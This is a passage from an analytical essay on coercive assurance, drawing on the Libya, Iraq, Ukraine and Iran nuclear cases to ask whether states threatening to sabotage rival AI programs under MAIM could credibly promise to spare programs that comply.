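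This secrecy made a deal easier to reach, but it is less clear that it made Libya trust the deal more. Pauly considers the secrecy a form of assurance, though he concedes that there is less direct evidence of how Libya received these signals than of the coercers' efforts to send them. Tobey also gives more ordinary reasons for it. A leak would have embarrassed Qaddafi and made the talks impossible to sustain in Washington, and the intelligence services already had a working channel.

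### What the Iraq war did and did not do

During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Qaddafi had given up his weapons five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, implying that Qaddafi had acted out of fear.

Pauly finds that fear alone did not bring agreement, and that each time the American threat grew, Qaddafi wanted more assurance before he would act. After the September 11 attacks, according to Libya's foreign minister at the time, Bush warned Qaddafi through the president of Algeria to give up his weapons or Bush would destroy them. Libya offered help against terrorism, and around the same time it bought Khan's centrifuge plant. When the invasion of Iraq began, Qaddafi suspected that the talks he had just opened were a trap. By the time Saddam was captured in mid-December, the Libyans had already disclosed the most secret parts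 of their nuclear program. The capture made Qaddafi hesitate over a nearly finished deal, suggest a delay, and ask again whether the United States would try to overthrow him.

Blair telephoned Qaddafi on December 18 and they talked for half an hour. Qaddafi worried that he would seem to have given in to Washington, and that the Americans would attack once he admitted having the programs. Blair told him that if he made a clear statement, Britain and the United States would respond positively. Libya made the announcement the next day.

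This refutes the five-day story, but it does not show that the threat was unimportant. Kappes believed that the quick defeat of the Taliban had deeply impressed the Libyans. In *Libya Renounces Weapons of Mass Destruction*, DeSutter, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, credits sanctions and intelligence along with American willingness to depose Saddam. The war probably gave Qaddafi more reason both to want a deal and to fear one, so somebody had to address his fear before he would commit himself.

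### The promises, one by one

The coercers gave their word in several forms over about five years.

| Date | Who, and in what form | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2001 | William Burns, the American negotiator, in private talks | The United States has no interest in regime change |
| November 2003 | Bush, in a message that Kappes delivered | A "personal desire for friendship" |
| December 18, 2003 | Blair, by telephone | A positive response to a clear statement |
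| December 19, 2003 | Bush, in public | Libya's "good faith will be returned" |
| June 26, 2006 | Britain, in a signed letter | No threat or use of force against Libya, and support at the Security Council if others attack it with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

Libya disarmed without a written pledge that the United States and Britain would not attack it. It had asked for nonaggression pacts, and they had replied that it must give up its weapons first. President Bush instructed his negotiators to offer Libya a return to the community of nations if it declared and dismantled everything, and to promise no further concessions. In his public statement, he said that Libya could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations." He also called on it to join fully in the war on terror and offered American help if it pursued internal reform. He did not say what the United States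 would do if Libyans rebelled.

The two sides understood the agreement differently. DeSutter wrote that the United States and Britain "did not offer specific promises or rewards," saying only that they would reciprocate good faith. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* (Cigar 2012), a study for the Marine Corps University, quotes Saif al-Islam telling a Saudi-owned newspaper that the United States had "committed itself to defend us." The Libyan government also said that cooperation would allow it to obtain defensive weapons. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Libya wanted a strong commitment to the regime's survival but did not get one, and that exactly what the negotiators promised remains unclear.

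Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's hardest considerations was whether disarming would make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising against him. Qaddafi disarmed without a written commitment about this danger, which eventually destroyed him.

Britain went further in 2006, in a joint letter with Libya. The two countries promised not to use force against each other's territory or independence and to respect the principle of noninterference in each other's internal affairs, according to the text that Britain's ambassador to the United Nations sent to the Security Council (Jones Parry, 2006, *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006*). They also recalled a commitment not to organize or encourage civil unrest in the other country. Britain tied its promises of assistance to Libya's decision of December 2003 and said it wanted that decision to be an example to other states.

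Britain's pledge not to use force left a large gap. Its wording follows the UN Charter, which forbids force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations but lets the Security Council authorize military action. A lawyer could therefore argue that the pledge still allowed Britain to intervene with the Council's approval. That argument is harder to make about the clause on civil unrest. The United States had no plans for a similar letter, according to Nguyen's *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*, and an American official said in August 2006 that it was too early to consider one.

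### What left Libya, and what Libya got

Libya disarmed quickly. On the night of January 25, 2004, a US Air Force transport plane landed near Tripoli with its insignia painted over, because Qaddafi wanted no spectacle. It carried about 55,000 pounds of cargo, including centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets and uranium gas, to secure storage at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In March a cargo ship took another 1,000 tons, or 55 truckloads, according to *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014). The ship's load included more than 38 tons of special steel for centrifuges, five Scud-C missiles with their launchers, and parts of a factory for converting uranium.

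Libya also destroyed more than 3,000 unfilled chemical munitions, but it did not declare everything. After Qaddafi fell, the interim government announced that it had found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the American and British teams had missed.

In return, the United States lifted its main economic sanctions by September 2004 and released about $1 billion in frozen Libyan assets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that June. In October 2007 Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council. Washington also "muted its opposition to" Qaddafi's regime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2003 Bargain with Qaddafi*.

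Qaddafi thought this was too little. By November 2004 he was asking the United States, Europe and Japan for more security guarantees. The officials Braut-Hegghammer interviewed over the next two years felt cheated because the economic boom they expected had not come. In November 2009 Libya temporarily held back a shipment of enriched uranium that it had agreed to give up, and Saif al-Islam complained about the slow pace of trade, arms sales and "respect." By then Libya had little else to withhold, because it had delivered nearly everything in the first few months. Its rewards came over years and at the other side's discretion.

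### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011, protests against Qaddafi turned into an armed uprising. His forces recovered and advanced on the rebel stronghold of Benghazi, and he promised to show no mercy to those who resisted. On March 17, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorized member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, established a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it, and Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained. The bombing began on March 19, and NATO took over the campaign on March 31.

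Reuters' *Iran's Khamenei* reported that the White House at first denied seeking regime change. But the air campaign continued until the rebels had won. They took Tripoli in August. On October 20 NATO aircraft struck a convoy in which Qaddafi was fleeing Sirte, and rebel fighters caught and killed him. Russia and China objected that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a government.

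The 2003 bargain seems to have played almost no part in the American decision. More than half a dozen participants told New York Times reporters that nobody in the Situation Room had discussed how turning on Qaddafi would look to other states that Washington wanted to disarm. Pauly found that only three of six participants' memoirs, including Barack Obama's, mention nonproliferation. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, and the discussion moved on. Burns, who had negotiated with Libya and served in the State Department in 2011, writes in his memoir that Qaddafi kept his side of the bargain on terrorism and the nuclear issue.

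Perhaps the most troubling detail for anyone designing such a promise is that nobody appears to have weighed the promise to Libya and decided to break it. Officials were dealing with an emergency, and a promise about weapons did not seem relevant.

In a letter to the US Congress and the European Parliament during the bombing, Qaddafi pointed out that Libya had given up its nuclear program voluntarily. Saif al-Islam told Russian television that the war was "a good lesson for anybody," and a person close to Qaddafi told a Russian reporter that his only regret was ending the nuclear work.

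### What North Korea and Iran said they had learned

North Korea responded within days, on March 22, 2011. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country," according to a South Korean newspaper quoted by PRI (2011). In a fuller English version, published in the American communist paper Workers World as *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, he also said that Washington had coaxed Libya with sweet words such as "guarantee of security." He concluded that North Korea's policy of putting its military first was right. *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings* (Hwang, 2011) reports that a State Department spokesman, Mark Toner, replied the same day that the bombing had "absolutely no connection" with Libya's renunciation of its weapons.

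A day earlier, in a speech for the Iranian new year, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had compared the incentives Libya received to candy given to a child, and said that Iran had been right to expand its nuclear facilities instead. According to Saif al-Islam, Iran and North Korea also told the Libyans privately that they had made a mistake, though his word is the only evidence for this.

North Korea returned to the theme again after a nuclear test in February 2013, when its state news agency wrote of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programs halfway (Transcend Media Service, *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*).

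These statements are weak evidence that Libya changed anyone's policy. North Korea had ruled out following Libya on January 9, 2004, three weeks after the announcement, when a spokesman said that expecting such a change was "as foolish as expecting a shower from a clear sky" (UPI, 2004). It then tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the 2011 war gave it a better argument for a choice it had already made. The war may also have had an effect that official statements would not reveal. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone left in the North Korean elite who favored a nuclear deal would now keep quiet.

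The argument came back in 2018, when President Donald Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un. In April Bolton, by then the national security adviser, said he had in mind the Libya model of 2003 and 2004, meaning rapid and complete dismantlement. The North Koreans protested that Libya had been at an early stage of development, while they already had nuclear weapons. In May Trump said he was not thinking of the Libya model, but he described it as the destruction of the country and suggested North Korea might suffer the same if it made no deal. After Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning and a North Korean vice minister insulted him, Trump canceled the meeting, but he reversed himself and met Kim in June.

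The phrase was first used to promote coercive assurance. Bush and Blair had wanted other governments to see that a state that disarmed would do well. In 2018 American officials used it to describe what would happen to a state that refused to disarm, but their listeners remembered that it had happened to Libya after it agreed. *The Wrong Model*, an article in a Columbia University journal, also contrasts the quiet Libyan talks with the public taunts of 2018, which made it harder for either side to save face. Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, had summed up the lesson of Libya as "if you have nuclear weapons, never give them up."

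### Was a promise broken?

Pauly thinks Britain went back on written commitments to Libya, and the United States went back on an assurance that had persuaded Qaddafi to disarm, though it was never put in a formal document. Burns had told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change, but the United States later helped overthrow Qaddafi.

Toner's answer is that Britain and the United States had promised better relations in exchange for disarmament, and that no one had promised to stand by while Qaddafi crushed a revolt. This is accurate about what the Americans said in public, but it is a weaker defense of Britain, which had written of noninterference and civil unrest. It also ignores the purpose of the promise. Qaddafi had asked whether he would survive if he disarmed, and a narrow reply that he took as a yes had helped persuade him to agree.

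Keeping the nuclear program probably would not have saved Gaddafi. Libya had never enriched uranium on any useful scale and its supplier's network was collapsing, so if it had refused the deal, it would probably have entered 2011 under sanctions, with crates of parts that could deter no one. It might also have been attacked sooner. World Politics Review suggested after his fall that NATO might not have intervened against a Libya with nuclear or chemical weapons. The mustard shells Libya kept gave it no protection, though, because no one outside the country knew about them. If Saif al-Islam's five-year estimate was right, Libya could have had a bomb by about 2009, two years before the uprising, so his regret was at least consistent with what he believed.

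Libya's fate did not stop Iran from accepting limits on its nuclear program in 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death. In a later policy brief, *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025), Pauly takes this as evidence that determined diplomacy can overcome a bad reputation. The case is encouraging, but Iran gave up much less than Libya had. Because it kept a reduced nuclear program, Iran could accept a deal even if it believed Libya had been foolish to hand over everything.

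The argument over whether the promise was broken matters less to a threatened government than to the coercer, because the government's estimate of q, the chance of a strike despite compliance, has to include strikes for every reason. Qaddafi's compliance removed only one of the reasons for attacking him.

### What carries over to AI

A promise to spare AI programs below some threshold could fail in the same way. Suppose a state keeps to the agreed limit on autonomous AI research, and five years later a crisis breaks out over a blockade or a coup. Its rival's officials may want to disable the state's data centers because they help run the war effort, just as Iran hit Gulf data centers in 2026 for reasons unrelated to any capability limit. The officials could truthfully say they had promised nothing about wartime, but the state would still lose its AI program.

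Compliance could also make that attack easier. Inspectors who check that a program is below the line learn where its equipment is and how it works, and the rival would still know this in the next dispute. Libya's experts faced a similar problem when they showed their sites to American and British intelligence officers.

The comparison is limited because Qaddafi gave up the only weapons that might one day have deterred the United States, whereas China or the United States would keep a nuclear arsenal whatever it agreed about AI. Neither needs to fear an air campaign like the one in 2011, and their greater worry would be sabotage short of open war. Libya's position is closer to that of a smaller state with valuable data centers and no nuclear weapons.

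A state that threatens sabotage could promise only that it will not attack a program because of the program's capabilities, or it could promise to leave compliant data centers alone in any dispute. The broader promise is worth more to the target but is harder to keep, because a government that used the promise to shelter military computing would soon tempt its rival to break it.

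## Iraq, Ukraine and Iran: other promises a threatened state will remember

A government weighing such a promise would look beyond Libya, probably to Iraq, Ukraine and Iran next. In each case it would want to know what the coercers demanded, what they promised, and what they did once the target complied.

### Iraq: disarmed but not believed

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council demanded that Saddam Hussein's government give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify this. In return, paragraph 22 of the Council's Resolution 687 offered to end economic sanctions. France and Russia came to favor easing the sanctions step by step as Iraq complied, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

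Iraq did disarm, but largely in secret. In 1991 it destroyed or dismantled most of what it had not declared, along with the records that could have proved it had done so, according to a 2004 CIA study that Pauly draws on. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to include only activities that outsiders already knew about. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought disclosing more would give the United States a pretext to attack.

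Braut-Hegghammer calls this predicament the "cheater's dilemma." A state that has stopped cheating can prove it only by showing how much it cheated. If it reveals everything, the coercers may take this as proof that it can't be trusted, but if it holds something back, they will notice the gaps and conclude that it is still cheating.

Iraq held back information for four years, admitting what a site had been for only when inspectors produced evidence. American officials called this "cheat and retreat." In August 1995, Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers what he knew. Within two weeks, an Iraqi agent had steered the inspectors to a chicken farm Kamil owned, where the government had locked boxes of weapons documents in a henhouse.

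The CIA later judged Iraq's disclosure a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, but at the time it made things worse. It revealed that Iraq had done more work on loading biological agents into bombs and missile warheads than the UN had suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was very good at lying. The inspectors began investigating how Iraq hid things and asked to search Saddam's palaces. Iraqi officials took this as a sign that the weapons were only an excuse for overthrowing him.

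Meanwhile the United States was backing away from the promise of relief. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." If sanctions would continue either way, accepting inspectors only added a burden. Iraq had stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left in December, and American and British forces bombed the country for four days.

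Pauly admits that his theory can't explain why Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when he faced invasion and had little hope of being spared. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, recalled an almost frantic Iraqi search for evidence, but the government had destroyed most of it eleven years earlier. In March 2003 President Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, while saying privately that American forces would go in even if he left.

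Iraq lied to inspectors for years and never gave an account that they could verify, so it is fair to say that it had not earned sanctions relief in the early 1990s. By 1997, though, the United States was saying openly that disarmament would not be enough, so Iraq could no longer earn relief by disarming. Pauly thinks that after 1998 Washington may have stopped trying to change Iraq's behavior and used the sanctions simply to keep it weak.

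An AI program could face the cheater's dilemma too. Suppose a state secretly lets AI systems run a forbidden research project, then loses its nerve, shuts the project down and deletes the models and logs. It is now complying but has destroyed the evidence. Because models are easy to copy, a rival that later learned of the project would have good reason to doubt that every copy was deleted.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

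When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Russia and the United States pressed Ukraine to send the weapons to Russia and join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear arms. Ukraine agreed, and the last warheads left in 1996.

Ukraine's main written assurance was the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States on December 5, 1994. The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They promised not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defense or otherwise in line with the UN Charter, and not to use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it joined a nuclear-armed ally in attacking them. If Ukraine faced aggression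 involving nuclear weapons, they would seek help for it from the Security Council. All four would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

Nobody promised to fight for Ukraine. Most of the memorandum is coercive assurance.

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, counts both among the public violations of coercive assurances. Vladimir Putin argued in March 2014 that the overthrow of Ukraine's president might have produced a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. By that reasoning, a change of government in the target state can release a coercer from its promises.

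The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine little recourse if a signatory broke it. Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, and Russia did not attend. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and China have the same veto, so either could block the Council from acting if the other accused it of sabotaging a compliant AI program.

The warheads probably would not have protected Ukraine, since it could not launch them without years of work and would have faced isolation for keeping them. But the breach is more blatant than the one in Libya, because Russia attacked borders it had signed a promise to respect.

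### Iran's partial retreat in 2003

Iran has been through this several times, beginning with a concession it made without any American promise.

In August 2002 satellite images revealed that Iran was hiding a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a possible heavy-water plant at Arak. It also had a secret bomb program, the AMAD Plan, with a budget of $100 million for five warheads. The following spring the United States invaded neighboring Iraq, citing a weapons program that did not exist. Washington wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely, and the IAEA demanded a full account of its nuclear work.

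That autumn, some advisers urged Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to make concessions, while others urged him to press on toward a weapon. He chose a course in between. Iran dissolved the AMAD Plan, suspended enrichment and accepted tougher inspections while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. But it moved some of the weapons research into civilian settings and hid the rest.

The Europeans offered Iran trade, but the United States, whose army Iran was worried about, stayed out of the talks. Iran reportedly proposed a "grand bargain" in a letter that reached Washington through Switzerland, asking first that the United States stop supporting outside interference to change Iran's political system. Washington did not reply. The talks failed, Iran was enriching again by early 2006, and that February the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council. Asked that year about a pledge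 of nonintervention, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said, "Security assurances are not on the table."

Pauly counts Iran's response in 2003 as evidence against his own theory, because Iran made real concessions out of fear, without any assurance that it would be spared. But it conceded only what it could hide or reverse, and its suspension of enrichment lasted about two years.

### How negotiators made the 2015 deal believable

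The pressure that followed was mostly economic. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, after the United States and the European Union sanctioned its oil trade and central bank. In the summer of 2012, American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman, and on July 14, 2015, Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade. It would also ship out nearly all its enriched uranium, redesign a reactor and admit inspectors to more of its nuclear industry. In return, the other governments would lift the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear program.

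It wasn't obvious which sanctions on Iran were nuclear sanctions, because over three decades the United States had often used the same measures to punish Iran for its nuclear work, its missiles, its support for terrorism and its human rights abuses. Iranian negotiators feared that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and bring it back as a terrorism sanction. So President Obama kept the talks to the nuclear issue, and Iran insisted on annexes listing who would get relief.

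Iran's central bank was a hard case because the official reason for cutting it off was money laundering. "Of course it was aimed at the nuclear issue," Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official, told Pauly. The negotiators left the money-laundering label in place but unfroze the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. They also wrote a new Security Council resolution that separated nuclear sanctions from missile sanctions, and agreed that reimposing the same sanctions for another reason would violate the deal. Iran would not accept the deal until the resolution was settled.

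Opponents of the deal in Congress were another worry. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could undo the agreement with "the stroke of a pen." Obama did not have the votes for a treaty, so he planned to suspend sanctions by presidential waiver, and his officials negotiated a law that limited Congress's power to stop him. Congress could reject the deal by a deadline, but the president could veto the rejection, so opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to block it. The law passed 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House, two months before the deal.

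Israel was not part of the negotiations and had been considering an attack on Iran's nuclear sites for years. The Obama administration refused to give it the tanker aircraft and heavy bunker-busting bombs it needed for an effective attack. Meanwhile, the United States improved its own bombs and showed the Israelis its war plans, to persuade them that they could leave any attack to Washington. The administration also scheduled visits by senior officials, believing that Israel would not start a war while one of them was in the country. According to Samore, at one point a different American was arriving every week.

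Israel's internal debate about a strike had died down by mid-2012, around the time the Oman channel opened. Pauly treats the timing as evidence that Iran needed to see Israel under control before it would bargain. The timing is suggestive at best, because the European oil embargo also began in 2012 and could explain Iran's willingness to bargain. One of Pauly's own sources, the former official Colin Kahl, says the Iranians assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. If so, they had less need of reassurance about Israel in particular.

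The negotiators also avoided the cheater's dilemma. In 2011 the IAEA had published a detailed report on Iran's past weapons research, and the Americans had good intelligence too, so the deal did not depend on a confession. Iran kept denying that it had ever sought a bomb. "But we knew, and they knew that we knew," recalled Jake Sullivan, one of the American negotiators.

This got the deal signed, but Iran's old lies went uncorrected and could be used against the deal later. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole thousands of files on the weapons program, and in April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them as a reason to end the deal. Pauly compared the published files with the IAEA's earlier reports and found more detail but little that was really new.

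### What happened when Iran complied

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, and corrected this each time. The Trump administration reluctantly certified Iran's compliance in 2017. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal anyway and restored the sanctions. His administration then issued twelve demands that brought back missiles, terrorism and Iran's regional policy, which the negotiators had worked to keep separate from the nuclear issue.

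During the talks on the nuclear deal, Iranian diplomats had asked what would happen if a Republican became president. The Americans answered that agreements tend to last, and that a president who walked out would face international criticism. According to Kahl, the Iranians believed that the United States would end up isolated if it broke the deal. The other parties did object when the United States withdrew in 2018, but it threatened to punish foreign firms that traded with Iran, and the firms' governments could do little about it.

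Pauly treats the aftermath as a natural experiment. Iran had negotiated concessions when its oil exports were a little over a million barrels a day. Under the renewed sanctions, exports fell back to that level, and by 2020 they were below half a million. This time Iran expanded its program, eventually enriching uranium to 60 percent. Because the economic pain was at least as bad as before, Pauly concludes that the difference was the assurance. But the demands had also grown, and Iran may have been waiting for Trump to lose the next election, so the comparison is less clean than he suggests.

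After President Biden's election, Iran returned to indirect talks with the United States in 2021. By the sixth round, the two sides had settled most of the technical questions. Iran then asked for a written commitment that no future American government would scrap the nuclear deal again. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." The talks broke off in June.

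### Two attacks during negotiations

Trump returned to office in 2025 and in March wrote to Khamenei, giving Iran 60 days to reach a new agreement. American and Iranian envoys began meeting in April through Omani mediators. By then Iran was well past the limits set by the 2015 nuclear deal, and on June 12 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its nonproliferation obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before a planned sixth round of talks. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites later that month.

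Shortly before Israel attacked, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment site, in its nuclear complex at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day of the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Afterward Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites, which violates its safeguards agreement.

The two governments resumed talks in February 2026, while the United States assembled a large force near Iran. Washington wanted Iran to destroy its main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium, and Iran balked, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mediaite's *Mediator in U.S.-Iran Talks Says 'Peace Deal Is Within Our Reach'*. The third round took place in Geneva on February 26. Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, who was mediating, then flew to Washington and went on television to describe what Iran had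 offered.

The Omani mediator, Albusaidi, said that Iran would stop accumulating enriched uranium, dilute what it had and turn it irreversibly into fuel, under full verification, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium, Oman mediator says*. He also said that Americans could take part in the checking for the first time. But a correspondent pointed out in SCETV's *On the Brink*, an American public television broadcast, that Iran had not necessarily agreed to stop enriching, and Albusaidi himself said that some issues remained open.

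The United States and Iran had agreed to hold technical talks on March 2 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran*, 2026). Trump said he was "not happy" with the progress. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the strikes killed Khamenei (Davenport, *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, 2026). For days Trump had signaled that he was interested only in Iran's nuclear capability, but he called for regime change as the bombing began (Vinjamuri, *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy*, 2026).

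Albusaidi may have been too hopeful, since a mediator has reasons to talk up a deal. Rathbun (2026), in *Failure of US-Iran talks was all too predictable*, was less surprised by the outcome than Albusaidi was. Nobody can now find out whether Iran would have done what Albusaidi described.

The circumstances on the three occasions when Iran suffered for its nuclear program were quite different.

| Date | How far Iran was complying | What was under negotiation | What the coercers did |
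|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Within the limits of the 2015 deal | Tougher terms that Trump wanted | The United States left the deal and restored sanctions |
| June 2025 | Far over those limits, and newly found in breach by the IAEA's board | A replacement deal, with talks due in two days | Israel attacked, then the United States |
| February 2026 | Under no working agreement, and keeping inspectors out of bombed sites | Stockpiles and verification, with technical talks due in two days | The United States and Israel went to war |

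The only time a coercer clearly punished Iran after it had complied was in 2018. When the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026, there was no bargain yet to break, and it could say that Iran was defying it. But those attacks damaged the belief that a target is safe while it works out how to comply. Complying with any complicated demand takes months of meetings and inspections, and a target that expects to be attacked during them has less reason to start.

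The Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out in *Conflict* that the United States had now bombed Iran twice during nuclear negotiations, and that North Korea would be watching closely. On March 17 an Israeli strike killed Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, who had been involved in the talks, leaving fewer people in Tehran with the standing to make a bargain.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

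A ceasefire paused the war on April 8, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum that was supposed to end it. Fighting broke out again in July. Negotiators then missed the memorandum's August 17 deadline for agreeing on the nuclear program and sanctions. By early December Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed and the United States was blockading Iran by sea, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

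On November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores its most enriched uranium, and asked for access to count the uranium. The Arms Control Association notes that the war did not destroy Iran's program. The war also left inspectors knowing less about the program than they did before June 2025.

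Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that his country did not trust the United States but would still negotiate. He said in an interview covered in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) that Washington could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking steps that would let the two sides discuss them. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the same interview, he said Iran distrusted the United States because it had attacked during negotiations, which Iran had never left.

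### The comparison with MAIM

In September 2025, between the two attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in AI Frontiers that MAIM is a form of preemption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts." They were answering critics who judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. Under MAIM, they explained, a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked.

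The comparison with Iran makes the promise harder to believe. A target can control whether it crosses a line, but not what its rival perceives. If the rival strikes whenever it feels threatened, staying behind the line protects the target only as long as the rival stays calm and has accurate intelligence. Iran also shows how an attack can destroy the visibility that MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to be able to see into each other's projects, but after the bombing Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

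MAIM's proponents could reply that Iran suffered the kind of unstructured preemption that MAIM is meant to replace. MAIM includes sabotage that escalates in steps, continuing talks about where the lines are, and verification. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate in kind. These are good answers, but they amount to a claim that MAIM should not work the way preemption has worked in Iran.

In the earlier model's terms, the strikes probably raised both p and q. Governments now have more reason to believe that the United States will bomb a program it considers dangerous, and less reason to believe that negotiating or letting inspectors in will prevent an attack.

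### Why targets still concede

After all this, it may seem strange that any government would accept such a promise. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly asks why any weaker state would be so naive as to strike a bargain with the United States.

His answer is again the concession gamble, which leaders may take without trusting the coercer if defiance looks worse. A coercer with a bad reputation can also improve the odds through steps specific to the bargain, such as separating its demands, restraining others who might attack, and showing the target what the coercer already knows. Khamenei warned his officials in April 2015 not to trust the other side's smiles, but he let them conclude the deal three months later.

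The reply holds up, but Pauly acknowledges its limits. Although the sanctions were hurting Iran in 2021 and both sides wanted a deal, he thinks the United States could not overcome having so recently broken its word to Iran. He finished the book before the attacks of 2025 and 2026, which presumably made American promises even harder for Iran to believe.

Araghchi's offer to negotiate suggests that Iran hasn't ruled out gambling on another deal, though it may risk less this time. In 2015 Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. The secretary of its Supreme National Security Council has since insisted that none will leave the country under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. This may be a bargaining position, but a government would also take it if it expected the other side to renege and wanted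 to be able to reverse its concessions. An AI power with the same expectation would probably be much more willing to pause a training run, which it could restart, than to give up its chips.

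## Stating what must be given up and what will be left alone

A government has to know what a rival is asking for before it can judge whether the rival will keep its word. Iran's negotiators spent months establishing which sanctions were tied to which demand. Threats against AI programs face a more basic problem, because there is not yet an agreed description of what the target must not do.

### The line that MAIM's proponents draw

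In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja name intelligence recursion as the activity most worth deterring. They distinguish this fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. In a post on X, Hendrycks described it more concretely as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects it to take months and to be noticeable from outside.

The MAIM paper also describes the threat as aimed at "destabilizing AI projects," and its appendix lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among critical capabilities. A government could stay well away from recursion and still wonder whether a model that knows a lot of virology puts its data centers at risk of sabotage.

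Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack gives the other side a clear line to respond to. David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that recursion can serve as a line. It might run its course in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. A rival might also approach it in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. And the relevant skills are hard to see from abroad, since even developers can't predict how good their next model will be, and a model can improve considerably after training. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, also argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes.

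Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is long enough to act. If those projections are wrong, they think the inspections MAIM calls for would let states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

Abecassis's argument about speed concerns whether the threat would work, but the promise depends on the same facts. A coercer that thinks it has months to act can wait until a program crosses the line, but one that thinks it has only days will be tempted to strike programs that merely look ready to cross. Good models and plenty of chips would then put even a compliant state at risk. If Abecassis is right, a state could comply fully and still face a high q, the chance of a strike despite compliance.

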